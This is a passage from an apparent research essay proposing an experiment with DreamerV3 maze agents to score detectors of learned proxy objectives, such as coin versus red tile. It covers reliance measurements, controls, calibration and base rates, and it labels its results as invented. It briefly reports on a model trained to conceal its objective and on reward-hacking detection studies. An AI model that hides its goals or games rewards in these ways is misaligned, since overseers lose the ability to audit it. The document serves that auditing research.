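The benchmark reduces the dependence on one training method, but the experimenters still chose each behaviour and trained the model to show it. When the coin and the tile are correlated in training, the network's own biases, rather than an experimenter, determine which one it learns.

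### Whether a reward head is a fair test

This difference is a strong argument for testing detectors on reward heads. Suppose that 100 agents train on the same kind of correlated mazes and differ only in their random seeds. If some reward heads learn the coin and others the tile, their training data can't explain the difference, and a detector can't succeed by recognizing which objective the experimenters planted. The experimenter can still find out which feature each head learned by presenting the coin and the tile separately and reading the predicted rewards. Small maze agents also need so little compute that the experimenter can train many of them, whereas the auditing game had one model. If a method can't tell the two groups of reward heads apart under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

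The opposing argument is that the label removes most of the difficulty. With it, we know that a reward prediction exists, where it is and that it is a number. Anyone who can run the network on new mazes can then find the answer without a special method. A detector that reads every reward head correctly could still fail on the other three networks, because the maze mouse had goals that depended on its surroundings, the Sokoban network's preference for short paths was not stored as a value, and Anthropic's model had learned to conceal its objective.

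A reward head may also favour different features from a mesa-objective. The head is trained on the reward for each step, while a mesa-objective develops only because it leads to successful actions. A red tile visible from far away, for example, could be more useful for choosing a route than for recognizing when a reward arrives. Results about which features reward heads tend to learn may therefore not apply to mesa-objectives, even if a detector works equally well on both.

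A detector can also fail this test despite correctly identifying the actor's goal. For example, DreamerV3's actor might pursue the red tile when the reward head has learned "coin". Scoring against the head would then count "red tile" as an error, even from a detector designed to infer the actor's goal. The test is fair only if the detector aims to identify what the reward head uses, or if the experimenter has confirmed that the agent's reward head and behaviour agree.

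Because of those limits, a detector's failure on a reward head is more informative than its success. An experimenter can make success more meaningful by hiding the label and the head's output from the detector, so it must use the rest of the network. The Sokoban network is a harder test because it has no reward head, though researchers already understand much of its planning. They could train it on levels where every target has a second, irrelevant marking, then separate the marking from the target and check whether a detector can predict which one the network plans towards.

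## A worked experiment: separating the features and scoring detectors

The coin-and-tile experiment below is a proposal that combines parts of existing studies to test a reward head, and its results are invented. The agent is DreamerV3, whose reward head is easy to find and read. The mazes come from MiniGrid, a set of simple, modifiable grid worlds. Nijjer's MiniGrid agents had about 19 million parameters each, so training hundreds of agents that size should be feasible.

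### Building the mazes

Researchers have already used MiniGrid for related tests. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* uses six modified MiniGrid tasks. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, used the DistShift task, where the goal and the lava stay in place during training and move in testing. Marton's policy was a decision tree, so the misgeneralization was visible in its rules. A neural reward head has no such rules, so the experimenter has to infer from its predictions which features it uses.

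Each training maze is 9 by 9 squares and contains one coin, which lies on the only red tile. The walls and the coin's position are random, so location can't become a third predictor of reward. Reaching the coin earns the agent a reward of 1, however long it takes, and ends the episode. Some mazes also contain keys on green tiles, and reaching these earns nothing. The head can learn from these mazes that objects and coloured floors are not valuable in general, but the coin and the red tile still always appear together.

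The way the maze is drawn can create an unintended proxy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found one when they trained a network to predict the true reward in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block, and it covered the block when it got there. The network learned to predict 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. When they removed the block, the network predicted a reward close to 1. When they added a second block, it predicted close to 0 even when the agent reached the first.

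A reward head could likewise learn "no coin in sight". To prevent this, the experimenter should draw the agent as a thin outline so that the coin and the floor stay visible beneath it. The image should also leave out the score. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, Michaud and colleagues found that the score display, which changes when the player scores, was the region with the most consistent influence on predicted reward.

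At every training step, the program should also record whether the agent is on a coin and whether it is on a red tile, and stop if the two differ. Even a small share of exceptions changed what some CoinRun agents learned.

The experimenter first runs a pilot with about 30 agents. If every head learns the tile, a detector has nothing to distinguish, so the experimenter should make the tile less available, for example by shrinking the red patch, until some heads learn each feature. That setting then stays fixed for all the main runs, because if the patch size varied between agents, a detector could succeed by relying on the size instead of the head.

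One hundred agents would give a reasonable estimate of how often heads learn the tile. If 30 of them did, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 21% to 39%. Each agent counts once, however many test mazes it sees. The experimenter has to save every agent's weights, because rerunning the same seed may not reproduce the agent. Nijjer found that the same seed could lead to very different training runs.

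### Four readings from each maze

After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and saves the entire world model, because the latent state drifts during training and a head only fits the model it trained with. The test uses 500 new mazes, each in four versions. The walls and the agent's path are the same in all four versions, which differ only in whether the target square has a coin and whether its floor is red or grey.

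A script should choose the path, because an actor that ignores coins on grey tiles would produce few readings for them. The changed square must look the same from the first image onwards. The experimenter then records the predicted reward at the step when the agent arrives. Nijjer used the most probable latent code for such readings instead of a random sample, which removes one source of noise.

A useful first check is whether the readings come from the right step. In familiar mazes, the prediction should be near 1 on arrival and near 0 one step earlier. In one of Nijjer's comparisons, a programming error misaligned the latent states and actions by one step, and agents trained to copy their own successes lost the skill. He caught the error because copying successes should have preserved the skill.

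Suppose that one agent's average predictions are as follows.

| | Red tile | Grey tile |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| No coin | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Changing the floor from grey to red raises the prediction by 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 when there is a coin and by 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74 when there isn't. The head's reliance on the tile is the average of the two:

reliance on tile = (0.78 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.76

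Adding a coin raises the prediction by 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.23 on a red tile and by 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 on a grey one:

reliance on coin = (0.23 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.21

The interaction measures whether the effect of one feature depends on the other:

interaction = 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04

An interaction of 0.04 is small, so this head roughly adds the two features and gives the tile between three and four times as much weight as the coin.

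The two reliances always add up to the difference between the "both" and "neither" predictions, here 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. Correlated training pushes those predictions towards 1 and 0, so the reliances of any well-trained head will add up to about 1. The separated test measures how the head divides that total between the two features.

Reliance alone would not distinguish all five of the rules that fit correlated training perfectly:

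| Rule in the reward head | Reliance on tile | Reliance on coin | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red tile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin and red tile together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either one | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last three rules have the same reliances but would lead to different behaviour. An agent with the "either one" rule would treat a bare red tile as fully rewarding, while an agent with the "together" rule would assign it no value.

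Averages can also hide differences between mazes. An average prediction of 0.75 for bare red tiles could mean about 0.75 in every maze, or 1 in three quarters of them and 0 in the rest. In the second case, something else in the maze must be affecting the prediction, and the experimenter should look for it before describing the head as a mixture.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies a similar test to language models that call tools. During training, factual questions carried a formatting cue and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required a program. When a mathematics question carried the cue, the model searched the web. The paper groups examples by label and cue, then compares the error in the worst group with the average error, which can be low even if the model relies on the cue. For the invented head, the worst group is the coin on a grey tile, where the prediction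 is 0.80 too low. Calculating that error requires knowing the correct reward, but measuring reliance does not.

### Agents with a known reward

Two groups of comparison agents train on the same kinds of mazes, where the coin and the red tile appear separately as well as together. One group earns a reward only for coins and the other only for red tiles. In both groups, reaching either feature ends the episode, so the end of an episode doesn't reveal which feature is rewarded.

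The coin group's reliance should be near 1 on the coin and near 0 on the tile, and the tile group should show the reverse. If the coin group's reliance on the coin is only 0.5, the coin may be too small to see, or the agents may need more training. A low reliance on the coin after correlated training would then be hard to interpret. The comparison agents also show how much training each feature needs when nothing competes with it, which is a rough measure of availability.

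The comparison agents are less suitable for scoring detectors. Their training data differ from those of the correlated agents, so a detector might pick up on differences in training rather than in objective, just as fine-tuning leaves detectable traces in language models. A detector that fails on the comparison agents is probably not worth testing further, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on agents whose training data were ambiguous.

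### Three kinds of ground truth

To score a detector, the experimenter needs to know the agent's objective, which could mean the reward rule in the environment's code, the feature that the reward head relies on, or the goal that the agent pursues. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the organizers trained a model to pursue a known objective so that they could judge the teams' answers. When an agent is trained on correlated features, the experimenter doesn't know in advance which objective it will learn.

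For correlated agents, only the head's reliance and the agent's behaviour can serve as ground truth, and neither is known until the experimenter separates the features and measures it. The reward rule can't serve as ground truth because it only describes what the designer intended. If the code rewards coins, the experimenter could change it to reward red tiles without changing any number in the training data, so a network trained on those numbers could have learned something other than the intended rule.

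| Ground truth | How the experimenter gets it | Correlated agents | Comparison agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rule | Read the environment's code | Doesn't determine what the network learned | Does determine it, if training succeeded |
| Head's reliance | Four readings per maze | Available after the test | Confirms that training succeeded |
| Goal in behaviour | Let the agent choose between the features | Available after the test | Confirms that training succeeded |

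The features the head relies on don't always predict how the agent behaves. Michaud and colleagues trained new policies on their faulty reward function, including in a maze with two goal blocks, where its predictions were badly wrong. These policies earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct function. Reaching a block hid one of the two blocks, which raised the predicted reward, so the faulty function still rewarded the right behaviour. Michaud and colleagues point out that the function would fail if some object in the maze could remove all the blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

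A detector that inspects the reward head should therefore be scored against the head's reliance on the tile, and one that infers goals from actions should be scored against the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also decide in advance how to treat mixed cases. One option is to call a head proxy-led if its reliance on the tile is above 0.6, intended-led if below 0.4 and mixed if in between. Nijjer committed to his predictions and pass marks before running his experiments, which prevents anyone from choosing the cut-offs that make a favoured detector look best.

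### Other explanations and how to rule them out

The most immediate problem is that the separated images are unfamiliar. In the invented example, removing the coin from a red tile lowers the prediction from 0.98 to 0.75. This could mean that the head responds to coins, or that it predicts less reward for any unusual image. The experimenter can check by making irrelevant changes of a similar size, such as painting a wall blue beside a coin on a red tile. If that also lowers the prediction to 0.75, the original drop is not evidence that the head uses coins. Removing a feature in several ways also helps, such as by replacing the red floor with grey, blue and green.

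A stronger control also trains the world model on images of separated mazes, with the reward and continuation losses switched off for those images. This trains the encoder and decoder on the images without teaching the reward head what rewards to predict for them. The extra images could still change what the latent state represents, and therefore which feature the reward head learns. The experimenter should therefore train some agents with the extra images and some without, and compare how much they rely on each feature.

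The continuation head can make the agent's behaviour a misleading guide to what the reward head has learned. Suppose that at a coin on a grey tile the predicted reward is 0.20, the continuation head predicts that the episode goes on, and the critic's estimate of later reward adds another 0.70. The total is about 0.90. At a bare red tile, the predicted reward is 0.75 and the continuation head predicts that the episode ends, so the total is 0.75. An actor trained on these returns would choose the coin even though the reward head relies mostly on the tile. The experimenter can detect this by taking the same four readings from the continuation head, and can also retrain the actor with the correct endings supplied by the environment's rules.

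The critic needs to be measured separately because it can learn a different proxy than the other parts do, as it did in CoinRun. The experimenter should record its estimates a few steps before arrival, with each of the four versions of the target square, because on arrival the episode is over and there is no future reward to estimate. If the critic favours the coin and the reward head favours the tile, the agent's choices may depend on how far away the two features are.

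Even when the reward head and critic agree, the actor's behaviour may not match them. The behavioural test places a coin on a grey tile in one direction and a bare red tile at the same distance in the other, and records which the agent reaches first, if either. It should also include mazes with only one of the features, to check that the agent can still navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for lost skill by scoring their agents on the proxy goal, which they never used for training. In the chest mazes, where a proxy score was hard to define, they counted the keys the mouse carried, since any beyond three were useless. The test also needs a baseline for accidental contacts, which an invisible object can provide.

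Finally, an agent that keeps learning during the test can correct its mistake. Each visit to a bare red tile would train the reward head to predict zero reward there, so the experimenter must freeze all the weights and keep the test episodes out of the replay buffer.

A later experiment could unfreeze them and count how many examples it takes to change the head's rule, but that number would depend on where the agent goes. A tile-seeking agent would soon discover its error, while a coin-seeking agent whose head has the "either one" rule might never step on a bare red tile and so never correct the error.

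Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, describe an extreme case. A model has to predict reward from two features, and the agent can reach the state that would show which one is reliable only by repeating one action n times. Random behaviour reaches that state with a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a million if n is 20. To address this, they give the agent a separate reward for reaching states that test the model's assumptions. In the maze, this reward would send the agent to both bare red tiles and coins on grey tiles, regardless of which it normally prefers.

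### Replacing the reward head

Even if most agents with a tile-led head also walk to the tile, the head may not be causing their behaviour. The head and the actor learned from the same mazes, and both could have come to rely on the tile because it was easier to detect. To test whether the head causes the behaviour, the experimenter has to change the head and see whether the behaviour changes.

The experimenter should freeze one agent's world model and use separated examples to train two new reward heads on its latent states, one to predict reward only for coins and the other only for red tiles. A head taken from another agent would not work, because each agent's latent state arranges information differently. Instead of training new heads, the experimenter can edit the original head's weights until it no longer relies on the tile. In either case, the experimenter should use the four readings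 to check that each new or edited head works as intended.

Copies of the actor then train in imagination, each with a different head. Their imagined rollouts must start in separated mazes, because in correlated mazes the coin head and the tile head predict the same rewards and the actors would receive the same training. The frozen dynamics predictor must therefore work in separated mazes, and the extra unrewarded images also help with this.

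DreamerV3's critic could still learn from the old reward after the experimenter replaces the reward head. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 article, reports that the critic's loss on stored experience has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined rollouts, and uses the real rewards in that experience. If the stored episodes include separated mazes with their true rewards, the critic will learn about coins even when the new head rewards only tiles. To prevent this, the experimenter should start with a new critic and switch off the loss on stored experience.

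A failure to change the actor's behaviour could also be a failure of training. The usual actor–critic method failed to restore a lost skill in Nijjer's frozen world models, and in one run it also ruined a different skill, whose return fell to 0.08. An experimenter should therefore also try copying the highest-scoring imagined rollouts, which did work there, and include a copy of the actor that retrains with the original head. Invented results from such a test might look like this:

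| Reward head during retraining | Reaches bare red tile first | Reaches coin on grey tile first | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Tile head | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Coin head | 6% | 90% | 4% |

Here the actor's choices follow the head, and the actor's skill stays the same. If all three rows looked like the first, it would mean the head has little influence on behaviour, at least with this much retraining.

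The table would show that a reward head can steer the actor. It would be weaker evidence about how the original actor got its preference, because the original head kept changing during training and the actor learned from every version of it. Saving the agent at regular intervals would help show which changed first. If the head's reliance on the tile usually rises before the actor starts to prefer the tile, the head is more likely to be the cause. If the actor's preference appears first, something else must have contributed.

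### Scoring detectors without giving them the answer

In a fair test, the detectors can't use the reward head's predictions for the separated features. One researcher should keep the results of the separated test, and another should run the detectors without access to them. The detectors can be tuned on one set of agents with known answers but should be scored on a different set.

Some studies of reward hacking, where a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, use similar precautions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the detectors received copies of six training runs with the unbiased scores and the signs of each planted shortcut removed. The experimenters had recorded the step at which each model began to exploit its shortcut and used those records only to score the detectors.

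*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses expert labels for 2,156 of its 15,247 episodes. The rest were labelled as hacking if at least three of the paper's six detectors agreed. Scoring the detectors on labels they had produced themselves would have been circular, so the paper reports accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. On those, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. The maze agents need no expert judgement, because the test with the features separated provides a label for every agent.

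The results should also include how much help each detector got. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which auditors looked for undesired behaviour in image classifiers and language models. Methods based on adversarial attacks were right every time on the image classifiers, but they used hints from the team that built the models. In the maze experiment, one version could give no hints, another could reveal that two features always coincided, and a third could name the coin and the red tile.

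Four kinds of detector would each need different information:

| Detector | What it receives | What it estimates | What its score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The agent's choices between other pairs of objects | Whether the agent will choose the tile over the coin | The agent's behaviour |
| Attribution maps | The network and correlated images | How much the tile affects the predicted reward | The head's reliance |
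| Probes | Latent states and the head's weights | Whether the head uses the tile's direction in the latent state | The head's reliance |
| Disagreement | Several reward models trained on the same data | Which situations have an uncertain reward | How much the agents' heads differ there |

The detector should predict whether the agent will choose a coin on a grey tile or a bare red tile after seeing only other choices, such as a coin on a blue tile against a key on a red one. Goal inference would be trivial if the detector could watch the test choice itself. Brown and Young similarly predicted held-out pairs. Because an agent's choices are only indirect evidence about its reward head, a second score could measure how well the same method predicts the head's reliance on each feature.

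Attribution maps estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The detector could add up the influence of the coin's and the tile's pixels in an ordinary training image and report the tile's share of the total. Michaud and colleagues used such maps to form their hypothesis about the hidden goal block, then confirmed it with altered images. They recommend the maps mainly for suggesting hypotheses, because a map shows which pixels matter but not what rule the network applies to them.

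Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, scored attribution maps in a way that would suit the maze experiment. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs, and added a misleading signal, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class. Before testing any detector, they checked what each classifier had learned by adding the signal to new images and measuring how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a classifier "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" only if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

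Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether the maps differed between the two groups. Users could confirm from the maps that a classifier relied on a visible signal they already knew about, but the maps were less effective when the signal was a blurred background. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting a signal in classifiers that did not use it. In a separate study with 200 participants, no method helped people who had not been told about the signal. Among those who had been told, only people using a concept-based method benefited, and only when the signal was visible.

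The maze experiment would be harder in one respect than the study by Adebayo and colleagues, which concentrated on clear cases, because correlated training may produce many heads that use both features. An experimenter should therefore report how closely a detector's estimate follows the measured reliance across all agents, as well as its accuracy on heads that rely mostly on one feature.

A probe that only checks whether the latent state encodes the tile would probably give the same answer for every DreamerV3 agent, because image reconstruction favours keeping details the task does not need, as *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) also suggests. A useful detector must also estimate how strongly the reward head responds to the direction the probe finds. The experimenter should report scores for detectors that are allowed to use the head's weights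 separately from scores for those that are not.

Disagreement between reward models can show that the training data leave a reward undetermined. But it is the same for every agent trained on those data, so it can't identify which agents learned the tile as a proxy for reward. It should be tested on whether the models disagree most in the situations where the agents' own reward heads differ.

The models in such a group must also differ enough to reveal disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues made 25 reward models for each task and size by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time in two of the tasks. Models that shared a pretraining run tended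 to overrate each other's choices. In the maze experiment, training 20 reward heads on one frozen world model could therefore hide disagreement that 20 separately trained world models would reveal.

### Discrimination and calibration

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an agent is to be proxy-led. Discrimination is how well the scores separate proxy-led agents from intended-led ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proxy-led agent scores higher than a randomly chosen intended-led one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how well the scores match real frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the agents with a score of 0.7 are proxy-led.

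A detector can separate the two kinds of agent without being well calibrated, and it can be calibrated without separating them. Suppose half of the agents are proxy-led. A detector that gives every proxy-led agent 0.9 and every other agent 0.8 has an AUC of 1, but if its scores were read as probabilities, they would imply that 80% of the intended-led agents had learned the proxy. A detector that gives every agent 0.5 is calibrated on average but cannot tell the agents apart.

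*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of the practical difference. In a study of 2 million patients, two models of heart disease risk had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the better calibrated model.

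Calibration also takes more data to measure. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the condition and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. For the maze experiment, that means at least 200 proxy-led and 200 intended-led agents, not counting those used for tuning. For a smaller experiment, Van Calster and colleagues consider it reasonable to check only whether the scores are too high or low on average and whether they are too extreme.

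### How common proxy-led agents are

A detector's alarms become less reliable when proxy-led agents are rare, even if the detector itself is no worse. Sensitivity is the share of proxy-led agents that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other agents that it flags by mistake. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula for the probability that a positive result is right. With the false-positive rate written out, it is

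P(proxy-led given positive) = s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, the share of agents that are proxy-led. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and tests 1,000 agents:

| | Half are proxy-led | One in twenty is proxy-led |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-led agents | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
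| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |

If one agent in twenty is proxy-led, about two thirds of the alarms are false. The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% for 90% of its alarms to be correct at the same base rate and sensitivity.

This matters for the maze experiment because the tile is chosen in the pilot to produce plenty of both kinds of agent. A detector calibrated on those agents would give scores that are too high in a population where proxies are rare. If the base rate in the new population is known, Bayes' rule can correct the scores. For example, a score of 0.90 from a population where half the agents are proxy-led means odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of the new population is proxy-led, multiplying by the new base-rate odds of 1 to 19 gives 9 to 19, or about 32%.

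A second detector can make an alarm more convincing only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If another detector with the same error rates also flags the agent, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability that the alarm is correct rises from 32% to 81%. If both detectors make their mistakes on the same agents, the probability stays at 32%. Two attribution methods applied to the same network might well share mistakes, as the related judges do in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Testing both methods on the 400 agents with measured reliances would show how often they fail together.

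The correction for base rates also assumes that the sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as generally stable for a given medical test, but this is doubtful for detectors of learned objectives. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the success of the same auditing tools depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. An experimenter should therefore repeat the scoring with other pairs of features, such as shape and position, and with other tile sizes, keeping the setting fixed within each group of agents. If the error rates differ between groups, the 32% figure will not apply to a new kind of agent, even one with a known base rate.
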